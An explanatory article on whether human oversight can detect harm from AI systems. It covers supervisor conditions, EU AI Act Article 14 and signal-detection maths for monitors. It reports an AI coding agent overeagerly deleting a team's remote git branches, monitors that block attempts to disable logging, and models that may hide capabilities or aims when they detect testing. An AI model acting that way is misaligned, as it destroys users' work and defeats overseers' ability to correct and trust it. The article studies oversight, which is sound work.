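# Can human oversight of AI systems detect harm? What meaningful supervision requires

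## What supervising an AI system involves, and how harm escapes notice

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it causes or is about to cause harm. Examples include a radiologist checking a scan-reading program's findings and a programmer approving a coding assistant's commands. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Assigning a person to watch a system, however, does not guarantee that they will notice harm.

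A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues, which lets it answer questions and write computer code. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that plans and acts using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative systems by this capacity to act directly on their surroundings. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor is an automated system that reads another system's actions, reasoning or internal states and flags suspect ones. The supervisor is whoever oversees the system, usually a person.

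### Oversight, control and supervision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The paper grew out of a 2025 seminar and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. In its definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a bystander doesn't count, and an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an appointed overseer who signs off every output and catches nothing harmful is not providing effective oversight.

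Several people can share the work of supervising an AI system. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital program that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. A developer tracks the program's performance over many patients and retrains it if accuracy drifts, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. Each has different information, and the radiologist may have no way of seeing how the program performs across many patients.

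Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead use "supervision" as the umbrella term for control and oversight. Control consists of operational measures, taken before or while the system runs, that are meant to prevent failure, such as isolating the system in a sandbox or requiring a person to approve its decisions. Oversight consists of review after the fact or work on policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to prevent future ones. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to watch, so engineers control it through built-in limits. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer and reverses it has overseen the payment system without having controlled that payment.

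Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the distinction between oversight and control is not always clear, because oversight can be "active", with people watching in real time and stepping in. A factory line with a quality inspector at the end can count as two systems, one overseeing the other, or as a single system that includes a human. They leave that choice to management, provided that management documents it.

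Gaube and colleagues' wider sense is more useful for asking whether people notice harm, because it includes both the person who approves an action beforehand and the person who audits it later. The narrower distinction is still useful because detecting harm and being able to prevent it are separate abilities, and oversight meant to prevent harm requires some means of control.

### Before, during and after the act

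"Human in the loop" can describe very different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several, including setting the goal, approving a plan, inspecting the finished product and investigating an incident, and notes that each comes with different information, time pressure and workload.

In the strictest arrangement, the agent proposes each action and waits for a person to approve it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally worked this way by default, asking the user before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Nothing happens until the person agrees, but the repeated requests are a steady drain on their attention. Users approve nearly every request, and in August 2026 Anthropic made an automated monitor the default in place of these prompts on several of its plans, according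 to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One way to reduce the burden without removing the person, proposed in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), is to pause only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval while the rest of the work continues. Timing is critical in any version. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes a request made after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

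A looser arrangement lets the agent run while a person watches and can interrupt. This is usually called "human on the loop", which Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define as supervision by someone who does not usually need to intervene for the system to keep working. In practice, the person may watch very little. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from a single large technology company, and found that they rarely monitored their agents in real time. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. They had divided the work into small tasks, which made it easy to glance at a run or skip checking it, and they relied on rough cues such as an unusually long running time.

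Usage data suggest a similar habit on a larger scale. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic analysis in which experienced users shifted from checking each action towards interrupting when something seemed unusual. That can be a sensible use of attention, but it depends on the harmful act looking unusual.

The developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They read the changed code, ran tests, and sometimes asked another model for an opinion. Review allows more time for thought than a prompt in the middle of a task, but the agent has already acted by then. After each correction, the developer also has to read everything again, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code too. Partly to avoid this, some developers prepared before the run by writing standing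 instructions, listing things the agent must never delete, and drafting the plan with it.

### Five steps from act to remedy

Gaube and colleagues name five preconditions for successful oversight. The relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly, the overseer must be able to act, and a workable intervention must exist. In order of time these give a chain of five steps:

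1. The harmful act leaves a trace.
2. Someone sees the trace.
3. That person recognises it as harmful.
4. The person intervenes.
5. The intervention stops the harm or repairs it.

An example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log runs through all five. Programmers often keep their code in git, a system that records the versions of a project. A branch is a parallel line of work, stored either locally on one person's computer or remotely on a server that a team may share. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the local branches. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness, in which the model takes more initiative than the user intended, and the agent's reasoning need not look hostile.

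The trace here is the command in the session record, together with the branches missing from the server. This step fails when no record exists, which is why Anthropic's monitor by default blocks attempts to disable logging. It can also fail for a more ordinary reason, when the evidence is split between different places. The vague request is in one person's chat window and the deletion is in a server log, and neither looks alarming without the other.

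Next, someone has to see the delete command. If the agent must ask permission, the command appears on the user's screen before it runs, but a tired user can press "approve" without reading it. If the user has switched the prompts off, the command is recorded in a log that perhaps nobody opens.

The harm is hard to recognise because the user has just asked for branches to be removed, and the command removes branches. To see the harm, the user has to notice that these branches are remote, know that colleagues may still need them, and judge that a loose phrase about cleaning up did not authorise a mass deletion. Automated checks can also misjudge what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor correctly identified the dangerous operation but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent to it.

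Intervention, the fourth step, is simple if the agent is waiting, because the user can refuse. If the agent is already running, the deletion may be over before anyone finishes reading the command. Manheim and Homewood call this a speed mismatch, in which harm occurs before a person can understand and react. A supervisor may also lack the authority to halt the system, or the intervention may not work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent mid-task did not correct it, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over.

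A refusal before the deletion prevents the harm. After the deletion, a colleague who still has a branch on their own machine can upload it again, but if no copy survives, the work may be gone. Anthropic treats the deletion as irreversible and does not report whether anyone recovered the branches. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents in general, and that some consequential actions may be impossible to undo.

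Because each step depends on the one before, losses multiply. Manheim and Homewood suggest that an organisation with no better measure could multiply three rates: the share of cases that supervision covers, the share of failures it detects in those cases, and the share of detected failures that it remedies. If these are 50, 80 and 90 per cent, supervision remedies 36 per cent of all failures (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). Remedying every detected failure would raise that only to 40 per cent, whereas covering every case with the same detection and remedy rates would raise it to 72. But wider coverage usually means more work for the same people, and detection may fall as coverage rises.

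The chain also requires a supervisor with knowledge, power to act, self-control and the right intentions. But even a supervisor with all four can miss harm because of the form it takes.

### Seven ways harm goes unnoticed

Some harm is rare, and a supervisor who has seen several hundred harmless commands in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be different. Anthropic could assemble only 52 real cases of overreach to test its monitor, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The company also tested the monitor for false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions, but it collected the two sets separately, so their ratio doesn't measure how often harm occurs.

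The volume of decisions is a separate obstacle, even where harmful acts are fairly common. According to Anthropic, developers using Claude Code face permission prompts that require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. They might review any one of these properly, but they will not review them all that way.

Harm can also come from the way systems interact, even when no single system is at fault. During the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief collapse of the American stock market, several trading algorithms interacted in a way that helped drive prices down. Each algorithm was working as intended, as Gipiškis and colleagues note, so an inspector examining only one of them would have found nothing to report.

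Discrimination in individual decisions often becomes visible only when many of them are compared. A recruiter who looks at one rejected application can usually find a plausible reason for the rejection. Someone has to compare hundreds of decisions to see that the program rejects equally qualified women more often than men, which is why Gaube and colleagues assign group fairness to longer-term oversight of aggregate data.

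Harm can also escape notice when it is beyond the supervisor's expertise. Manheim and Homewood observe that even people actively developing the software often miss the effects of a code change, so watching an agent make such changes in real time achieves little. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent a good while working out how to change a font size, because the agent had written the code.

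Even a full record of a model's behavior can mislead an evaluator if the model is concealing something. Casper and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested, since such a model may understate its harmful capabilities or hide that its aims differ from what its developers intended.

Finally, the damage may surface late. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing, in which software sends patrols to the districts where past records show the most crime. The patrols then record more crime there because they are there to see it. The new records appear to confirm the forecast, so the error can persist for a long time. The deleted branches could be a small example of this delay if a colleague returns to the work weeks later and discovers the loss only then, when the other copies are gone.

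## The conditions a supervisor must meet

To save the deleted branches, the user would have needed a way to refuse the command, an understanding of what it would delete, enough attention to read it, and the wish to prevent the loss. These four needs correspond to the conditions for an effective supervisor in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The paper takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that the four conditions are each necessary and together sufficient for a supervisor to be effective.

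### The four conditions

Causal power means being able to change what the system does or what follows from it. How much a supervisor needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard a program's ranking of applicants and report the fault to its maker. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence. A worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague and presses a broken stop button in time has knowledge, self-control and good intentions, and lacks only causal power.

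Committees can also lack the power to intervene. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The case comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

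Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system, the risk and the available remedies to act well, even if that knowledge is imperfect. For Sterz and colleagues, this includes knowing what the system is doing, which interventions exist, what each would lead to and which result would be best.

The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows what happens when supervisors lack accurate information about what a machine is doing. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a technician who rapidly typed a particular incorrect series of commands could cause the machine to release radiation while its display indicated that it had delivered none. Technicians then gave the dose again, and six known accidents involved massive overdoses. The technicians could have stopped the treatment but didn't know they had a reason to, and nothing in Elish's account suggests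 that they were inattentive or careless.

Self-control means being able to decide on an action, carry it out and keep one's attention on the task. A supervisor who is having a seizure or has gone without sleep may lack it, and so may a healthy person whose job is dull enough. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, with so little happening that a normal person's mind would wander. The oversight then fails even though the controls work and the screens show what is needed. On their account, someone who hits a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would injure a worker, is still self-controlled, because self-control does not require slow deliberation.

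The last condition, fitting intentions, means wanting to do what the supervisory role is for, which here is reducing risk while giving suitable weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist supervisor of a university admissions system who has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

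Robodebt was an Australian programme that compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, since in theory the employees had the power and understanding to override the system. That seems right under Sterz and colleagues' distinction between pseudo-options and options that are real but unattractive. But fixing the problem was mainly up to the managers who set the targets.

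Real failures usually involve more than one unmet condition. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The advisers lacked both knowledge and power, and more training alone would not have helped those whose managers prohibited overrides.

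The conditions can also be hard to tell apart. Sterz and colleagues discuss "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a reliable system because nothing bad has happened for a while. They say this could be a loss of self-control or a change in intentions. The remedy depends on which it is, since shorter shifts might restore someone's attention but will not make them care about the job.

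Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions vague, because supervising a hiring program and supervising a factory robot require different things. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call supervisors effective when they are effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how much is enough. A hospital therefore can't use the definition to determine whether two minutes per scan gives a radiologist adequate epistemic access.

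### Moral responsibility and the case of the filter

Sterz and colleagues also define moral responsibility. A person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of their situation, and self-control. These are the same as three of the four conditions for effectiveness, which gives two short formulas:

- Moral responsibility = causal power + epistemic access + self-control
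- Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The plus signs mean "and", so extra knowledge cannot make up for a broken stop button. The second formula follows from the first by substitution. Anyone who rejects this definition of responsibility can reject the slogan and still accept the four conditions. On this account, the racist admissions supervisor is fully responsible but ineffective, and the Therac-25 technicians were not morally responsible for the repeated doses because they lacked the relevant knowledge. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying the definition in law, where responsibility has other meanings.

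Blocking harm does not require moral responsibility. A server filter that automatically refused any command to delete a shared branch would have saved the branches, even though a filter has no intentions and isn't morally responsible for anything.

This does not refute Sterz and colleagues, who are defining what makes a *person* effective and who say only that meeting the conditions is "usually" necessary for averting risks reliably. But the filter helps separate two things their definition combines, the ability to block harm and the ability to answer for decisions. To block the deletion, the filter needs rough counterparts of all four conditions: a connection that lets it stop the command, information that distinguishes shared branches from local ones, continuous operation, and a rule aimed at the right target. But it cannot answer for its decisions. If it blocks a legitimate deletion or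 lets a harmful one through, somebody else has to explain why the rule was there and decide whether to change it.

A supervisor can meet all four conditions and still miss harm, depending on what "sufficient knowledge" means. If it means having the right information and the training to understand it, a well-prepared supervisor can still overlook one bad command among several hundred. If it means knowing that this particular command is dangerous, then the supervisor must already have noticed the danger to meet the condition. Sterz and colleagues lean towards this second meaning, since they expect the supervisor to know that a risk is imminent. In that case, a job description or training certificate cannot establish epistemic access, and someone has to test whether supervisors actually notice harmful acts.

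The account therefore covers both detection and answerability but explains answerability better. It specifies when a person is in a position to answer for an outcome, but treats detection as something to be achieved within epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by the reduction in harm. Their measure shows whether oversight worked, and the four conditions help to find out why when it did not.

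Having to answer for their decisions may affect whether supervisors detect harm. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to justify their conduct may pay closer attention. They also suggest that a supervisor who must file a report after every override may let an error pass because they doubt they could defend overriding it. They offer both effects as hypotheses, without measurements of either.

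### Meaningful human control

A related idea, meaningful human control, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. Meaningful human control is meant partly to avoid responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

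*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases the idea on a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may see a strong reason to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to act on it, because the process behind their behaviour does not respond well enough to reasons. The paper extends this process beyond the human mind to include the machines through which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

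The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results so far are not enough, because the system must also respond correctly when circumstances change. For example, an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies gave good results by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

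The same test applies to the agent that deleted the branches. If it would have issued the same command whether the user meant local or remote branches, it was not tracking the user's reasons, even when it happened to guess right. A supervisor who sees only the correct guesses has no evidence of the problem.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them answerable for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition because the two kinds of understanding are split between two groups. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they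 lack training.

Tracing also deals with a difficulty for Sterz and colleagues' definition of responsibility. Under that definition, a supervisor who arrives at work drunk may not be responsible for missing an alarm, because they may lack self-control when it sounds. Most people would still hold them responsible. Philosophers usually explain this by tracing responsibility back to when the supervisor, still sober, chose to drink before a shift. The same reasoning can shift responsibility from the supervisor to a manager who scheduled three night shifts in a row or a designer who left out a warning light.

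The two accounts differ most clearly over intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. On their account, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons and its actions trace back to someone who understands them. They accept this result because they consider such control necessary but not sufficient for good outcomes. Sterz and colleagues require a supervisor to have fitting intentions, so they would not count the commander as an effective supervisor.

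Sterz and colleagues also focus on the person who oversees the system, whereas for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven the relevant reasons can belong to designers or legislators, and nobody need approve each action as it happens. For example, a city could keep a self-driving car under control by giving it separate lanes, so that it never meets the cyclists it cannot handle safely. They insist that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, not just someone to blame afterwards. Meaningful human control can reduce the amount of harm a supervisor has to catch, but a system could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions without anyone being in a position to notice a particular failure in time.

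### Blame without adequate control

A responsibility gap leaves nobody responsible, but Elish describes a different failure, in which the blame falls on someone who had only limited control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

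One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, letting cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

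Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that the headlines left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had put up with recurring faults, and the regulators who had tolerated poor standards. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power, and used it, but lacked epistemic access. "Blame without power" is therefore too narrow a description of the problem, because a person can have working controls without knowing enough to use them well.

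The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how a warning can mislead the people who depend on it. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings began to lose lift, which is called a stall. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The pilots had working controls and, in principle, the training to recover. But whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

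The driver's share of blame is larger in the third case, though still disputed. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The EDPS reports that the driver was watching a television show on her phone. Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and its system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking when the car was driving itself. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could face charges. American accident investigators later criticised both the driver's inattention and Uber's weak measures to keep her attentive.

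Operators do not always take the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, lawsuits and press reports focused on the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry had already established the fault. Her evidence consists of a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that moral crumple zones occur but not how common they are. It also suggests that an inquiry that stops at "human error" may leave the next operator with the same panel and the same missing indicator.

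### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to implement. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

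Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable supervisors to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column follows Sterz and colleagues' comparison of these abilities with their own conditions.

| Clause | What supervisors must be able to do | Corresponding conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Epistemic access |
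| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking | Epistemic access and self-control |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Causal power and self-control |

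The AI Act has little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues explain that the law governs actions, not private motives, although they note that heavy penalties give people a reason to comply. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to give their supervisors the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could do much of this and still set targets like Robodebt's, which reward people for not looking closely.

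The list has other weaknesses. Sterz and colleagues call it a loose collection that mixes a concrete stop button with a vague duty to enable understanding. It singles out automation bias but omits exhaustion and other common human problems. It covers the system's output but not its input, which a supervisor may need to see to recognise an error. Clause (a) refers to anomalies, but a single discriminatory rejection may not look like one. The main duty is to *enable* supervisors, so a provider could meet it even if the deployer's staff then miss most of the harm.

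Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Before the deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The wording of Article 14 has not changed since the EU adopted it, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026).

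Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. It allows some exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee click "confirm" and claim that a human made the decision.

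The EU's data protection authorities, acting together as the Article 29 Working Party, tried to close this loophole in guidelines issued in 2017. They said that human review must be meaningful, not just a "token gesture", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In terms of the four conditions, authority is a form of causal power, and competence supports epistemic access. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in its 2023 Schufa ruling, which treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, cite that ruling as one of two in which the court linked human intervention to fairness.

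It is harder to tell from the outside whether a particular review is token. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a program that estimated whether a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final decision, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the program's recommendation, and it warns that such a tool can effectively make the decision. Frequent agreement does not prove that the officers' reviews were token, since the program may often have been right. Cases in which it was wrong and an officer had the chance to notice would be better evidence.

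### Self-awareness, ethical judgement and emotional capacity

People also disagree about whether a supervisor needs self-awareness, ethical judgement or emotional capacity. Sterz and colleagues do not list any of these as a separate condition. Their definitions of the four conditions can be interpreted to include each of them, but they do not propose this themselves.

Self-awareness falls mainly under self-control. A supervisor who notices their mind has wandered can take a break or ask for help, and Sterz and colleagues suggest that training could help people notice sooner when they are becoming inattentive. Self-awareness also contributes to epistemic access, because knowing enough to act well includes knowing when one's own judgement is unreliable. A radiologist who realises they can't interpret an unusual scan can pass it to a specialist. The AI Act's clause on automation bias calls for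 a modest form of this awareness.

Ethical judgement fits under epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues say that supervisors may need knowledge of norms, society and culture to assess some risks correctly, and must know which effects of an intervention are most desirable. A supervisor could understand every technical detail of a hiring program, see that it rejects applicants who have taken parental leave, and still not recognise this as harm. This reading treats ethical judgement as a kind of knowledge, which some philosophers would dispute.

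Emotional capacity relates most closely to fitting intentions, since concern for the people affected can motivate a supervisor to protect them. Corrêa and colleagues identify empathy as one of three reasons for human oversight, alongside correcting errors and keeping someone accountable. They imagine a teacher who notices that a student keeps underperforming, talks to the student, and learns of an undiagnosed illness or caring duties at home. Empathy can therefore improve epistemic access as well, because the teacher's concern prompts a conversation that reveals facts missing from the marks. But another teacher might ask the same questions out of professional duty or because the school's rules require it. Sterz and colleagues' definition requires an intention to reduce risk but does not specify whether it must come from feeling.

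## Hits, misses and false alarms

Testing whether a supervisor notices harmful acts requires two measurements. The hit rate is the share of harmful acts that the supervisor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless acts that they flag. The hit rate means little on its own, because a supervisor who flags every act has a hit rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, which came out of statistics and the psychology of perception in the 1950s, combines the hit rate and the false alarm rate. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

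### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that evidence is noisy. Each act gives the supervisor an impression of how harmful it is. Harmful acts look worse on average, but some look innocent, and some harmless acts look alarming. Plotted on a scale, these impressions would form two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless acts and one, further to the right, for harmful acts. The supervisor picks a point on the scale and flags every act beyond it.

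Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the supervisor's threshold, measured from the midpoint between those centres. Both follow from the two rates:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that percentage of the area lies, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the supervisor cannot tell harmful acts from harmless ones. A positive c means they demand strong evidence before flagging anything, and a negative c means they flag readily.

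Suppose one supervisor flags 84 per cent of harmful acts and 16 per cent of harmless ones, while a colleague flags 50 per cent and 2 per cent. Both distinguish harmful acts from harmless ones about equally well, with a d′ of about 2, even though the first catches more harm. They differ in their criterion, which is 0 for the first and about 1 for the second. The second supervisor misses more harm because they are less willing to flag an act, so a course on recognising harm would not address the problem.

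Both rates depend on a standard for what counts as an error, and Langer and colleagues note that for unfairness someone has to choose that standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses their example of a hiring program that selects 30 per cent of female candidates and 40 per cent of male ones. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. That may be unfair under the standard the provider chose, but the overseer may still have to judge whether it is. With ten candidates of each sex, the difference is one person. Nobody can say whether flagging this program is a hit or a false alarm until someone settles the standard.

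### What raises sensitivity and what moves the threshold

Anything that makes harmful acts look more different from harmless ones raises d′. If a user is asked to approve the deletion of old branches, a note that the branches are on a shared server and that a colleague changed one yesterday would help. So would enough experience to recognise a remote branch by its name. A banner reading "Check carefully before approving" adds no information about the command. It may make the user refuse more often, but they will also refuse more harmless commands. A warning that appears only when a command affects shared work does give the user evidence about that command.

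In theory, incentives should work like the banner. A bonus for each catch changes what is worth flagging without changing what the supervisor can see. In practice, rewards may also affect how people search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

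Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how advice from an AI system affects the two quantities. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants worked alone, while others received a yes-or-no recommendation that was right 70 per cent of the time, either by itself or with an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. A "hit" meant spotting a theme that was present.

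Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, a change that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, and it fell furthest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group without recommendations showed no significant shift, though its members took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation.

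People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. This goes somewhat further than their evidence, since they recruited members of the public and gave each person only 20 puzzles. Sensitivity also rose in every group between the training round, which included feedback, and the test. So practice may improve sensitivity without protecting people from an interface that shifts their criterion.

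### When one action in ten thousand is harmful

Even a very sensitive supervisor can raise mostly false alarms. An AI agent might take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. If its supervisor has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the supervisor's d′ is 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6, which is far more sensitive than the two supervisors with a d′ of 2.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
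|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of roughly 10,000 alarms, only 90 are real, or about one in 112. This is because the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is low. One per cent of the many harmless actions is far more than 90 per cent of the few harmful ones. If each alarm takes two minutes to investigate, the supervisor's colleagues will spend 336 hours finding 90 harmful actions.

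Accuracy is a poor measure here. This supervisor judges about 99 per cent of the actions correctly, but one who never flagged anything would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

For half the alarms to be real at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, which requires a d′ of about 5. It may be easier to check only the actions where harm is concentrated. Suppose 50,000 of the actions affect shared data, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. A supervisor who checks only those 50,000, with the same two rates, gets 571 alarms, of which 72, or about one in eight, are real. However, the supervisor finds 18 fewer harmful actions than before.

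### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common harm is and on what each kind of mistake costs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard calculation. If p is the base rate and correct decisions cost nothing, it reduces to:

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

β* is a likelihood ratio. The supervisor should flag an act when the evidence is at least β* times as probable if the act is harmful as if it is harmless. β* rises as harm becomes rarer and falls as misses become more serious. When the two bell curves have the same spread, the matching criterion is c = ln(β*) / d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

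The supervisor in the example, with a d′ of 3.6 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, would have these best settings:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best criterion c | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 2.55 | 23 | 7 |
| 100 times | 1.28 | 70 | about 1,030 |
| 1,000 times | 0.64 | 88 | about 7,300 |
| 10,000 times | 0.00 | 96 | about 35,600 |

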